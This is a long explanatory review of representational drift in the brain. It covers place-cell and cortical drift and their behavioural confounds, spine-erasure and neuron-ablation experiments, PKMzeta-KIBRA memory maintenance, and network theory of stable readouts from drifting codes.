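If small differences in the surroundings caused most of the drift in the hippocampus, removing them in virtual reality should have slowed it noticeably, and it did not. This result is the best evidence that place codes drift in an unchanging environment. Those differences could still have an effect too small to detect, and virtual reality cannot control where a mouse looks or how alert it is. Like the earlier recordings on real tracks, the experiment also tests little of what a mouse remembers.

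About two fifths of the place cells kept their fields when only the first and fifth days were compared, so Dombeck overstates the change when he says in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds* that the same experience will involve different neurons every time. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* reports that only 5% to 10% of cells were consistently stable. This lower figure does not conflict with the first, because it counts all recorded cells, including those that were never place cells, and requires a cell to fire consistently in every session.

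#### More excitable cells drift less

Climer and colleagues found that the best predictor of a place cell's drift over the following days was its excitability, or how readily it fires, with more excitable cells drifting less. Part of this relationship could come from the measurement, because a cell that fires often produces more flashes from which to locate its field, and a field located more accurately is easier to find again.

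A direct test would be to raise the excitability of randomly chosen cells and see whether their place fields last longer than those of their neighbors. Until that is done, excitability can't be separated from other possible causes of stability that might accompany it, such as stronger synapses. Cells also differ in how precisely their firing marks a location. *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience* reports that a cell's precision on one day is associated with its drift over the next days, even when the drift follows a change in the reward the mouse expects. It is not yet known whether precision and excitability predict drift independently.

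The stable minority may also be temporary. If excitability protects a cell, the protection lasts only while the cell remains excitable, and *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* presents a model in which slow changes in excitability cause drift. The cells that stay stable over one five-day period could be entirely different from those that are stable a few months later, in which case they could not be the lasting core that the fixed-parameter account requires.

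### Arousal and running

Virtual reality fixes what is on the screen, but the brain's response also depends on the animal's state. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh and Clopath (2022) tested how much this matters by reanalyzing electrode recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of mouse data that other researchers had used to document drift in the visual cortex. Each mouse watched the same 30-second movie 10 or 30 times in one block, then the same number of times in a second block more than an hour later.

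As earlier analyses had found, responses differed more between blocks than within them. But the difference was greatest in mice whose pupil size changed most, a sign of changing arousal. In mice whose behavior changed little between blocks, responses stayed fairly stable, so the passage of an hour or more had little effect by itself. The relationship between changes in behavior and changes in responses was weaker in recordings with longer blocks, where behavior had more time to change within a block.

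Arousal could affect a neuron in two ways. It could multiply the neuron's response to the movie, or it could add activity that has nothing to do with the movie:

r = g(B) · S + N  or  r = S + B + N

Here r is the neuron's activity, S its response to the movie, B the effect of the animal's behavioral state, g a multiplier that depends on that state, and N noise. If arousal multiplied the response, the neurons that responded most reliably to the movie should also have changed most with pupil size. Sadeh and Clopath found no relationship between the two, which fits the second equation better.

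An unrecorded change in behavior can look like drift. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes in response to a scene, and 3 more if the mouse is running. If the mouse sits still on Monday and runs on Friday, the neuron fires 5 spikes on Monday and 8 on Friday in response to the same scene. An experimenter who knows only which scene was shown will conclude that the neuron's tuning has changed, even though it responds to the scene and to running exactly as before.

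The recordings from CA1 show how misleading this can be. Neurons there did not respond reliably to the movie, yet their activity became less similar between blocks, much as it did in the visual cortex. Some neurons are always more active than others, so the population's activity at any two moments is somewhat similar. When a change in arousal alters these average levels, the similarity falls, and a standard score counts this as representational drift even though CA1 does not represent the movie.

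Behavior may also contribute to the difference in stability between movies and gratings. Pupil size and running changed significantly between blocks of movies but not between blocks of gratings. But average responses were more stable for gratings even when the animal's state was similar in both blocks, so behavior cannot explain the whole difference.

Sadeh and Clopath compared only two blocks from the same day, which is too few to distinguish drift from fluctuation. They do not rule out that learning or plasticity causes drift over days and weeks. However, pupil size and average activity both rose gradually over the session, and a similar trend across weeks would look like drift even in an analysis of many sessions.

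### Human visual cortex

Gaze and arousal are just as hard to rule out in people. Roth and Merriam analyzed brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over many months, using the first 30 sessions from each person. The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

Each photograph appeared at most three times, so the two researchers could not compare responses to the same picture in every session. They instead built a model for each voxel in the primary visual cortex. The model predicted the voxel's response from the orientation and fineness of the patterns in the part of the picture that the voxel responds to. They fitted each model to one session and tested it on all the others. In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the number of sessions between fitting and testing increased.

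When the researchers next subtracted each voxel's average response in a session from its data for that session, the decline disappeared. Equalizing how much the responses varied made little difference. The drift was mainly in the baseline, the part of a voxel's response that is the same for every picture. Like the shared shift in the mouse codes for different enclosures, a change in the baseline leaves the differences between codes intact, which helps explain why the dissimilarities between pictures stayed stable.

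The baseline may have changed because people became less alert as they got used to the scanner, because the memory task they performed altered their responses, or at random. Roth and Merriam could not test whether alertness was the cause because the eye tracking was too poor to measure pupil size reliably. Each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If neurons changed their tuning independently, the changes would mostly cancel out, so these scans could easily miss the kind of drift seen in mice.

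#### Changes in where people look

Yuan and colleagues showed that changes in gaze could produce drift, but they recorded no brain activity. They used each person's eye movements to dim the parts of a picture that the person had looked at the least, then passed the result through CORnet-S, an artificial neural network modeled on the primate visual system. Although the network's weights stayed fixed, the activity in all four of its stages became less similar as the number of sessions between two viewings grew. This trend did not appear when the researchers shuffled the eye movements across sessions.

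The result shows that a system with fixed parameters can seem to drift because its input changes. But the number of sessions between two viewings explained only 0.12% of the variation in how much gaze differed (R² = 0.0012), because gaze varied greatly for other reasons.

Gaze may matter even less in Roth and Merriam's data. Yuan and colleagues let people look wherever they liked, and their gaze became more concentrated as pictures became familiar. Roth and Merriam's participants saw each picture at most three times and were told to keep their eyes on the center. Some probably looked around anyway, but the eye tracking was not good enough to tell how much this contributed.

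### How much drift remains after correction

What drives drift depends on the brain area. In CA1, Climer and colleagues controlled the environment and behavior and found no detectable reduction in place-cell drift. In the parietal cortex, models that accounted for a mouse's running still usually failed on other days.

The recordings from four cortical areas in the figure-8 maze allow a rough number. Correcting for movement lengthened the decay constant τ from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions. The rate of decline is 1/τ, so the share that remained is

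(1/11.4) / (1/9.5) ≈ 0.83

About five sixths of the drift therefore remained after the correction for movement. The true share may be lower, because this correction does not remove the effects of gaze or arousal. It could also be higher, because if a change in the code made the mouse move differently, the correction would remove some real drift.

No comparable figure exists for the visual cortex over weeks. Sadeh and Clopath's results suggest that behavior causes much of the change there within a day. They also point out that another group had found similar amounts of drift within a day and across several days, so behavior plausibly contributes a lot to the longer-term change too. Finding out how much would require measuring pupil and gaze over many sessions.

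### Elapsed time and experience

When a mouse visits a track every day, elapsed time and the number of visits increase together. To separate their effects on drift, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) imaged CA1 in mice that explored one familiar environment every two days and another every four (*Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*). Over 16 days, a mouse visits the first environment eight times and the second four times. The codes for both environments should change by the same amount if elapsed time causes drift, whereas the code for the first should change about twice as much if experience causes it.

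Both explanations were partly right, because place cells' average firing rates changed with the time between sessions, while their spatial tuning changed with the amount of experience. A cell's rate has changed if it fires 3 spikes instead of 6 at the same spot, and its tuning has changed if it now fires at the other end of the track.

Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, discuss this study together with one by Khatib and colleagues, who separated time from experience within a single day. In the Khatib study, mice ran back and forth for food on two similar tracks, joined by a small chamber with a door to each. They spent different amounts of time running on each track. The longer they ran on a track, the more the neural code for it drifted, regardless of how much time passed between visits.

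These results make drift in the hippocampus less of a problem for stable behavior than it first appears. A cell that fires more weakly in its usual place still signals the right place, so a fixed readout can tolerate many changes in rate. Changes in tuning are more harmful, but they happen mainly while the mouse is on the track, where the brain can use landmarks and rewards to correct its readout. Tuning should change little during a long absence, when this feedback is unavailable, so a memory could survive disuse.

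Drift in the prefrontal cortex seems to have a different cause. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compares recordings made seven days apart in mice that had already mastered a maze task. In one condition the mice performed the task every day, and in the other they stayed in their holding facility all week. Tuning changed equally in both conditions, and a model trained on the first recording predicted the mouse's position and the outcome of the trial equally well in both. The researchers conclude that time, not experience, causes the slow drift in this area. But the changes were small, so a difference between the conditions would be hard to detect.

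A week without practice did not make this code less readable. This is slight evidence against the maintained-function account, though a week is short and internal rehearsal may have continued.

#### New experience elsewhere

Experience in other places could also change the code for a familiar place, because the brain uses many of the same neurons for different memories. In network models such as the one in *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025), new memories partly overwrite old ones, which inevitably causes drift. If this happens in the brain, neural codes should drift more in mice that learn more.

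Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024) tested this prediction in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*. Mice repeatedly visited a familiar track over several weeks and spent an hour in a novel environment after each visit. Drift in the code for the familiar track decreased.

Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that the codes for different memories occupy separate regions in the space of possible activity patterns, so each new memory leaves less room for the code for the track to drift. The preprint *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* offers an explanation based on Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of synapses between neurons that are active together. A simpler possibility is that the excitement of a new place helps the brain consolidate the track visit just before it. Putting the mice in the novel environment several hours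 after the track visit, or before it, would help test that idea.

The result counts against the idea that unrelated new memories wear away old ones, though learning about the familiar track itself might still cause drift. The result also complicates Schoonover and colleagues' explanation for drift in the piriform cortex, in which smells in the home cage gradually overwrite the codes for test odors. If the two areas work alike, those smells could stabilize the codes instead.

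#### Transitions between episodes

GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift in the hippocampus was concentrated around the transitions between episodes, rather than building up steadily during an experience. This is hard to reconcile with Khatib and colleagues' finding that drift increased with time spent running, unless a longer run contains more transitions. Whether it does depends on what counts as an episode for the hippocampus, which could be a whole session or a single lap.

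Many researchers think that granule cells help distinguish similar experiences. Dombeck suggested to Live Science that drift does the same, by giving each visit to a familiar place a slightly different code. Silencing granule cells reduced drift, which fits this idea, but confirming it would require showing that mice with less drift are worse at telling visits apart. GoodSmith and colleagues describe drift as actively controlled by the circuit. Another explanation is that granule cells send variable signals to later areas, so silencing them removes variation that serves no purpose.

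### Why exposure speeds drift in one area and slows it in another

In CA1, more time on a track leads to more change in tuning. In the piriform cortex, daily exposure to odors slowed drift to 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for odors presented every eight days.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each session with an odor shifts its code by e degrees, and that the code drifts by v degrees a day between sessions. For daily odors, e + v₁ = 0.4, so e cannot exceed 0.4. For odors presented every eight days, e/8 + v₈ = 0.9, so v₈ must be at least 0.85. At least 94% of the drift on the eight-day schedule would therefore happen between sessions. This assumes that angles add up and that a session with an unfamiliar odor shifts its code no more than a session with a familiar one, which may not be true. But it suggests that piriform codes mostly change while the mouse is not smelling the odor, whereas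 tuning in CA1 mostly changes while the mouse is on the track.

Differences in measurement might explain part of the conflict. The angle between two odor codes depends on both how strongly neurons fire and which odors they prefer (their tuning). Geva and colleagues separated these two components for place cells. Daily exposure might stabilize firing rates in the piriform cortex but not tuning. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the similarities between odor codes also changed, which suggests that tuning contributed to the drift.

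The animals' behavior also differed: mice ran along the tracks for food or water but smelled the odors passively. Sadeh and Clopath point out that mice may change how they sniff as they lose interest in an odor. If sniffing becomes routine sooner for daily odors, the neural codes for those odors will look more stable even if the cortex has changed in the same way for all odors.

Another possibility is that repeated exposure affects the two areas differently because they have different functions. The hippocampus may need to distinguish visits to the same place on different days, while the piriform cortex has to recognize the same odor each time. Exposure would then update the hippocampal code but help keep the piriform code stable.

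An experiment that recorded both areas in the same mice could test these explanations. Mice would run along a track with an odor at each end, while the experimenters independently varied the number of visits and the days between them. The experimenters would also present some odors passively, measure sniffing, and calculate changes in rate and tuning the same way for both areas. If daily visits still stabilized odor tuning but sped up changes in place tuning, the conflict would reflect a real difference between the areas. If passive exposure stabilized the odor codes but active visits did not, the conflict would be due to what the mouse was doing. If the conflict disappeared once rate and tuning were separated, it would have come from comparing two different measures.

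*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* explains that the direction of the changes would also help identify their cause. Drift caused by synaptic volatility alone, meaning change that does not depend on activity or learning, should move the code at random, whereas drift caused by experience should tend to move it in directions that reflect what the animal has experienced.

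## Experiments that remove or alter synapses and neurons

Repeated imaging can show that a spine lasts as long as a skill, but not that the skill depends on it. In the mice on the rotating rod, another factor, such as how active the motor cortex was during training, may have improved both performance and the survival of new spines. Removing the spines and testing the skill again would help show whether the skill depends on them, but according to the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, researchers long had no way to do this.

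### Shrinking the spines that a skill enlarged

Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, built a protein that marks recently enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. Its working part is Rac1, which regulates actin, the protein whose filaments give a spine its shape. The group added three features to it:

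- A genetic switch makes neurons produce the protein only after their synapses have been active.
- A fragment of a synaptic protein holds it in spines that have just grown or appeared.
- A light-sensitive cap covers the working site of Rac1 until blue light opens it.

The group trained mice on the rotating rod, and the training enlarged existing spines in the motor cortex and produced new ones. UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that the marked spines were concentrated in 10% to 20% of the neurons, with about 100 in each. When the group shone light on the motor cortex, the marked spines shrank and the mice lost much of what they had learned.

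*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* included a control for the possibility that light or damage to the motor cortex had simply made the mice clumsy. The mice could still balance on the rod after researchers marked and shrank spines in the same area that training on a beam, a different motor task, had enlarged. The paper explains that more than half of the spines enlarged by beam training had not grown during rod training, whereas repeating the same task enlarged the same subset of spines again. The skill therefore depends on particular spines, although it may tolerate losing those that both tasks share.

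It is less certain that spine size is what matters. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* cites evidence that activating Rac1 speeds up forgetting. The light might have weakened the marked synapses through some other effect of Rac1, with the shrinkage as a side effect.

#### Recent skills and old ones

The experiment tested only a recent skill. According to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, light disrupted the skill immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. The protein marks only recent growth, and Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues think that by the second day it was marking spines that had grown spontaneously. If so, the light missed the spines that had grown during training, and the result doesn't show that the skill had stopped depending on them.

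Researchers therefore still do not know whether a skill learned months ago depends on the few surviving spines from its training. This tool cannot answer the question because it cannot pick out old spines. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* also points out that the tool can only shrink spines, so researchers cannot use it to enlarge them again and see whether the skill returns.

The two accounts disagree about whether a skill lost in this way should recover, so the timing of the test matters. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers used light to activate Rac1 in hippocampal CA1 neurons that had been active during learning. Memory worsened at once on day 4 but had recovered partly or fully by day 7, when Rac1 activity had also returned to normal. A test on day 4 alone would have made the loss look permanent.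 Because the light acted on whole neurons, it may have temporarily blocked access to the memory without destroying the synapses that held it.

Another group used the light-sensitive tool to study stress-related behavior rather than a motor skill. Chronic stress changes how mice behave, and the drug ketamine reverses some of the change while restoring spines in the prefrontal cortex. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* reports that shrinking the restored spines left the initial improvement intact but prevented it from lasting. The improvement therefore came to depend on these spines only after it had begun.

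### Destroying neurons in the auditory cortex

Removing whole neurons is a harsher test of whether a circuit can restore its function. In *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025) used a laser to destroy 30 to 40 neurons in the auditory cortex of each of ten mice. These were about 3% of the neurons they imaged but roughly a quarter of those that responded to the sounds in the experiment, because only 10% to 14% of neurons responded and the group chose its targets from among the most responsive.

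The group played 34 sounds to the mice on seven days over two weeks and correlated the population's responses to every pair of sounds. The resulting table, which Noda and colleagues call a map, measures representational geometry. In undamaged mice the map stayed almost the same throughout, although individual neurons changed their tuning. In the mice that lost responsive neurons, the correlations dropped the day after the procedure and returned to their earlier level within three days of the procedure.

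Two comparison groups show that the laser damage itself did not disturb the map. Ten mice lost a similar number of neurons that had not responded to the sounds, and nine had a sham procedure. The map stayed largely stable in both groups.

#### How the map recovered

Noda and colleagues argue that the circuit actively repaired itself, rather than the map recovering by chance as drift constantly brought new neurons into the population that responds to sound. Most of the recovery came from neurons that had not previously responded to the sounds. Among the most responsive neurons, the share of pairs with strongly correlated responses also rose, to at most three times its earlier level. Neither comparison group showed a significant rise, so ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers destroyed inhibitory neurons instead, the disturbance lasted longer, which suggests that inhibition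 helps to stabilize the map.

The circuit regained its earlier geometry with different neurons, which is good evidence for the maintained-function account. But the mice only listened passively, so the experiment does not show that their hearing got worse and then recovered. The map is relevant to behavior because it predicts which sounds mice treat as similar, but later brain areas would still have to read it from a changed set of neurons.

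The mice's ears and the earlier stages of hearing were also intact, so signals about each sound kept reaching the auditory cortex and could guide its repair. Other circuits, such as those that store learned preferences, may have no comparable source of information outside their own neurons.

### Growth after the loss of spines

Neurons can also compensate for lost spines. In *Direct evidence for dendritic spine compensation and regeneration in Alzheimer's disease models* (2025), Bhembre, Boskovic and colleagues attached a light-sensitive molecule to drebrin, a protein that binds actin in spines. Under green light, the molecule disabled the drebrin, and many spines collapsed.

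In slices of rat hippocampus exposed to the light, 37% of the spines disappeared within a day, compared with 18% in unexposed slices. The remaining spines grew by about 16% on average, and calcium signals in individual spines became stronger. New spines appeared more slowly. The number of spines fell to 67% of its original level after a day and had risen to 84% after a week.

In the slices, growth of the surviving spines made up for only part of the loss. If total input is proportional to the number of spines times their average size, the dendrites had about 78% of their original input after a day (0.67 × 1.16).

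The group then repeated the experiment in the cortex of living mice. The light worked less well there, so the main analysis covers only the 45 of 123 dendrites that lost more than 10% of their spines. The surviving spines were about 28% larger after a day. After a week, the dendrites had lost 22% of their original spines and gained new ones equal to 20% of the original number, so the total nearly returned to its starting level.

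Small spines grew in the slices, while large ones shrank slightly. Some of this pattern is probably measurement noise, because a spine that happens to look small one day tends to look larger the next. But the average size also rose, which noise would not explain. The growth also seems to be an active response. When the group used amyloid beta, a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease, to cause spine loss in cultured neurons, a drug that blocks protein synthesis prevented the surviving spines from growing but did not prevent the loss.

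Bhembre and colleagues measured spines and calcium, not behavior. Their images also show only the receiving side of each synapse, so the restored input may come from different neurons than before. This kind of repair could keep a neuron working normally without preserving a particular memory.

### Proteins that wear out before memories do

Even when a spine survives, its proteins are replaced. Most of the proteins that strengthen synapses last for hours or days, whereas memories can last for years. If a protein has a half-life of three days, only about 0.1% of the original molecules remain after a month (ten half-lives). In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it. He proposed that proteins at a synapse interact in a way that preserves the synapse's strength while new molecules replace the old.

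Forty years later, *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) presented evidence that a pair of proteins might work this way. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses by increasing the number of receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. Unlike related enzymes, it lacks the part that keeps them switched off until a signal arrives, so it is always active and its effect depends on how much of it is present. But nothing in the enzyme directs it to the right synapses. The group proposes that KIBRA, a protein that binds to both PKMζ and the glutamate receptors, keeps it at those synapses.

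The proposed process has five steps:

1. Strong activity at a synapse lets the neuron make new PKMζ, which it normally makes very little of.
2. The same activity brings more glutamate receptors to the synapse, and these hold KIBRA in place.
3. KIBRA binds PKMζ at that synapse and protects it from breakdown.
4. PKMζ keeps the number of receptors high, so the synapse stays strong and continues to hold KIBRA.
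5. As individual molecules break down, the remaining complexes capture newly made ones.

The last step is the hardest to explain, because a single pair of PKMζ and KIBRA molecules eventually separates and leaves nothing to capture replacements. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose that the pairs join into clusters of three or more, so that if one pair is lost, the others can still bind new molecules.

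A rough calculation shows how much clustering could help. Suppose each pair has a 30% chance of breaking down on any given day. A single pair then has about a 0.002% chance (0.7³⁰) of lasting 30 days. A cluster of three that replaces lost pairs by the next day disappears only if all three break down on the same day, which has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of happening. The cluster therefore has about a 44% chance (0.973³⁰) of lasting 30 days. A synapse with many such clusters could stay strong for much longer. The clusters are still a prediction, based on a mathematical model and on AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

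### Blocking the interaction

Tsokas and colleagues first looked for complexes of the two proteins in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated one set of inputs strongly enough to cause long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength. Three hours later, the layer that received those inputs contained more complexes, but neighboring layers did not.

The researchers then added ζ-stat, a small molecule that stops PKMζ from binding KIBRA. The strengthened synapses returned to their original strength, while unstrengthened synapses did not change. The strengthened synapses did not regain their added strength after the researchers washed the drug out, although only three recordings tested this. If the two proteins merely transmitted the effect of some other lasting change, the added strength should have come back.

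The group also tested memory in mice that stood on a slowly rotating platform and had to keep moving away from a fixed zone where they received a shock. A day after training, the researchers injected ζ-stat or a harmless solution into the hippocampus on both sides. Two days later, with the shock switched off, the mice that had received ζ-stat no longer avoided the zone. They could still learn to avoid a new zone as well as the control mice did, so the drug had not damaged their ability to learn or move.

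A second blocker, K-ZAP, which mimics the part of KIBRA that binds PKMζ, had the same effect on this memory. A version of K-ZAP with one altered amino acid had no effect on a day-old memory. K-ZAP also disrupted memory when the group injected it four weeks after training, long after the original molecules should have gone. Hsieh and colleagues later found that ζ-stat disrupted a four-week-old memory too, though with only five mice in each group.

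Tsokas and colleagues obtained a similar result for a learned fear. Mice trained to fear a tone froze when they heard it, but after an injection of ζ-stat into the amygdala, they froze no more during the tone than before it. However, ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not affect fear of the place where mice had been shocked, so mice must have at least one other way to maintain a memory.

These blockers act on every synapse they reach, unlike the light that shrank marked spines. They show that an established memory needs the two proteins to keep interacting, but not which synapses hold it. The evidence also comes mainly from one group of collaborators. Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026), from another laboratory that studies persistent enzymes at the synapses of the sea slug *Aplysia*, investigate related complexes in *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization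 and AlphaFold 3*. The results of altering the amount of KIBRA in mice are more complicated, since *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that both too little and too much of it impair memory.

### Mice that lack PKMζ

The main objection to this theory is that mice without the gene for PKMζ can still form long-term memories, and their hippocampal synapses still show lasting potentiation. ZIP, an older drug that researchers had used to block PKMζ, also erased potentiation and memory in these mice, so it must have acted on something else. Much of the earlier evidence for PKMζ depended on ZIP.

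Tsokas and colleagues reply that a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over when PKMζ is missing. If so, blockers specific to PKMζ should have no effect in mice that lack it. Consistent with this, neither ζ-stat nor K-ZAP affected these mice's potentiation or their memory of the shock zone. This is also good evidence that the blockers do not erase memory in normal mice through an unrelated side effect, because that effect should also have appeared in the mice without PKMζ.

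In a later paper, *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* (2026), many of the same researchers removed both enzymes by using a virus to delete the gene for PKCι/λ in the hippocampus of mice born without PKMζ. Potentiation now faded within one to two hours. During the first session, the mice learned to avoid the shock zone as well as the comparison mice did, but they did not remember it from one day to the next.

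This result supports the idea that one enzyme can replace the other. But the researchers deleted the second gene three weeks before training, so the mice may never have formed a long-term memory. Deleting both genes after the mice had learned the task would test more directly whether the enzymes maintain a memory. For now, the evidence that the enzymes maintain memories comes mainly from the blockers.

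If the reply is right, mice can maintain a memory with one enzyme in place of another, much as the auditory cortex can maintain a map with different neurons.

### The upkeep of a lasting spine

Spines also need upkeep to hold their shape. Some actin filaments in a spine turn over in seconds and others in minutes. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* describes a spine's volume as set by a balance between the filaments pushing outward and the surrounding tissue pushing back. Spines may also need the small amounts of glutamate that neurons release even when the neurons aren't firing.

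A persistent spine is therefore one that the neuron keeps rebuilding. The strength of a synapse may stay constant for months, but only because chemical processes keep restoring it. This upkeep is compatible with the fixed-parameter account because it preserves the synapse's strength itself, not just the output.

Mechanisms that maintain individual synapses would fail differently from those that maintain a circuit's output. If PKMζ and KIBRA work as proposed, existing complexes guide their own replacement, so a memory could last for months without practice or reward. But a synapse that loses its complexes has no local record of its earlier strength, which fits the finding that memory was still missing two days after the injections. The auditory cortex, by contrast, recovered its map after permanently losing neurons, presumably because other neurons and incoming sounds still carried the necessary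 information.

*The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* describes an experiment by Young and colleagues on animals that had learned to prefer a place where they received methamphetamine. Two days after training, the researchers injected the amygdala with latrunculin A, a drug that stops actin filaments from renewing themselves. The preference weakened, and spine density fell in the trained animals but not in the controls. This suggests that the preference depended on continual actin renewal even after the animals had learned it. Because the drug affects actin throughout the area, however, the experiment does not prove that the lost spines held the preference.

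## Theory of reading a stable output from a changing code

The auditory cortex recovered its map of sounds with different neurons, but a mouse can act on that map only if later neurons still read it correctly. The smallest network with this problem has one input x, one internal neuron and one output y:

y = b(ax)

The internal neuron's activity is h = ax, where x is the input and the weight a sets how strongly the neuron responds to it. The weight b sets how strongly the output responds to the neuron. If both weights are 1, an input of 3 produces internal activity of 3 and an output of 3. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, the internal activity doubles to 6, but the output is still 3. If a doubles while b stays at 1, the output doubles too. An experimenter who records only the internal neuron sees the same doubling in both cases and cannot tell whether the output has changed.

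### Different weights that compute the same function

Any pair of weights with ab = 1 gives the same output for every input. In a larger network, a matrix W₁ holds the weights from the inputs to the internal neurons, and W₂ holds those from the internal neurons to the outputs, so y = W₂W₁x. Now multiply W₁ by any matrix Q that has an inverse, and W₂ by that inverse:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The internal activity changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same. In the network with two weights, Q was the number 2.

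In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived equations for all the weights that solve a given task in linear networks, where each layer's activity is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity. In one example, a network learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea is a plant and is alive). They found weights for which the internal activity, plotted item by item, formed the outline of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly. They also found weights that made the internal activity of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified the training images.

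Braun and colleagues also simulated drift as a random walk through the set of solutions. The network had six inputs, 16 internal neurons and two outputs. At each of 100 steps, they changed all the weights slightly at random, then used gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce error, to return the network to a solution. A decoder trained on the internal activity at the start quickly became inaccurate, although the network's own output was still correct. They conclude that stable behavior does not require stable representations.

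However, the network's weights remained a solution only because gradient descent corrected them at every step. If a drifts from 1 to 2, something has to bring b down to 0.5. A large set of equivalent solutions lets the weights drift without changing behavior, but random changes will usually take them out of that set.

### Changes that do not affect a fixed readout

Changes in activity need no correction if they lie in the readout's null space, meaning that they leave its output unchanged. If a readout sums the spikes of two neurons, for example, its output stays the same when one fires an extra spike and the other fires one fewer. With 1,000 neurons and a single output, the null space contains 999 of the 1,000 dimensions of activity.

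Suppose the readout's weights all have the same size and together have a length of 1, which makes each about 0.03 (1/√1,000). A change in activity that also has a length of 1, spread evenly over the neurons, raises or lowers each one's activity by about 0.03. Each neuron then shifts the output by about 0.001 in one direction or the other. Because most of these shifts cancel out, their sum is typically

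0.001 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03

If every neuron's change had the same sign as its weight, the shifts would add up to 1. A change aligned with the readout weights therefore shifts the output about 30 times as much as a random change of the same size.

Random changes still add up. After k independent steps, each of length 1, the typical error is

√(k/1,000)

The typical error is 0.1 after 10 steps, 0.32 after 100 and 1 after 1,000. Say the output is 0.5 when the mouse should turn left and −0.5 when it should turn right. The typical error reaches 0.5, enough to reverse a turn, after 250 steps, or about eight months at one step a day. Redundancy delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. With 10,000 neurons and steps of the same total length, it takes 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, which is longer than a mouse lives but much shorter than a monkey's life.

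A population that drives many outputs has a smaller null space. If 1,000 neurons drive 100 independent outputs, the part of a random change that falls outside the null space is typically √(100/1,000), or about 0.32, of the change's total length, compared with about 0.03 for a single output.

#### When the readout's own synapses are imprecise

The calculation so far assumes that the readout's weights are exactly right. Hendler, Segev and Shamir (2026), in *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning*, gave each weight a random error and asked whether a larger population would compensate. In their model, a readout has to decide which of two intervals contained a target stimulus. The useful part of each weight is about 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, and the random part is typically κ/√N, where κ sets the size of the errors. With the model's other constants set to 1, the best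 possible readout has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

1/√(1/N + κ²)

With no errors in the weights, this ratio is 10 for 100 neurons and 100 for 10,000. If κ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.96 for 100 neurons and 2.00 for 10,000, so the extra neurons hardly help. At a ratio of 2, the readout is wrong about 2% of the time, however many neurons it uses. Each additional neuron adds signal, but its badly set weight also adds noise, and the total noise from the bad weights never falls below κ².

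Larger populations do help if the errors shrink faster as N grows. Hendler and colleagues argue that the less favorable case best fits the observed variety among neurons. In that case, a finely tuned readout does about as well as one that averages all the neurons, and adding another layer or feedback connections does not remove the limit. If they are right, the brain can rely on coarse features of a population's activity, such as its average, more safely than on a precise pattern of weights.

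#### Neurons that absorb small changes

Real neurons are nonlinear because they stay silent below a threshold and cannot fire faster than some maximum rate. In *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025), the weights of a model with both limits drift at random among values that give the right output through a fixed readout. If a neuron's threshold is 0 and its input falls from −2 to −2.5, the neuron stays silent, so the change has no effect. A drop of the same size would change the firing rate of a neuron operating between its two limits.

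Natrajan and Fitzgerald found that when the total size of the weights is only loosely limited, most solutions have many neurons that are silent or at their maximum. Random drift therefore tends to lead to these solutions, which tolerate further weight changes better than the solutions that learning first finds. This tolerance is a possible benefit of drift, but the same neurons are less useful for learning because small changes in their weights do not affect performance. The model also doesn't explain what keeps the network among the solutions, since it allows only changes that preserve the output.

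### Why preserved distances are not enough

Noise in the weights harms some solutions more than others. If a and b each change by a small random amount with variance σ², the output for x = 1 changes with a variance of about

σ²(a² + b²)

This is 2σ² for the pair (1, 1), 4.25σ² for (2, 0.5) and about 100σ² for (10, 0.1). Braun and colleagues proved more generally that the solutions least affected by noise in the weights are those that keep internal activity and readout weights small overall, and that these solutions differ from one another only by a rotation or reflection of the internal code. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023). In the network with two weights, the penalty would leave only (1, 1) and its mirror image (−1, −1).

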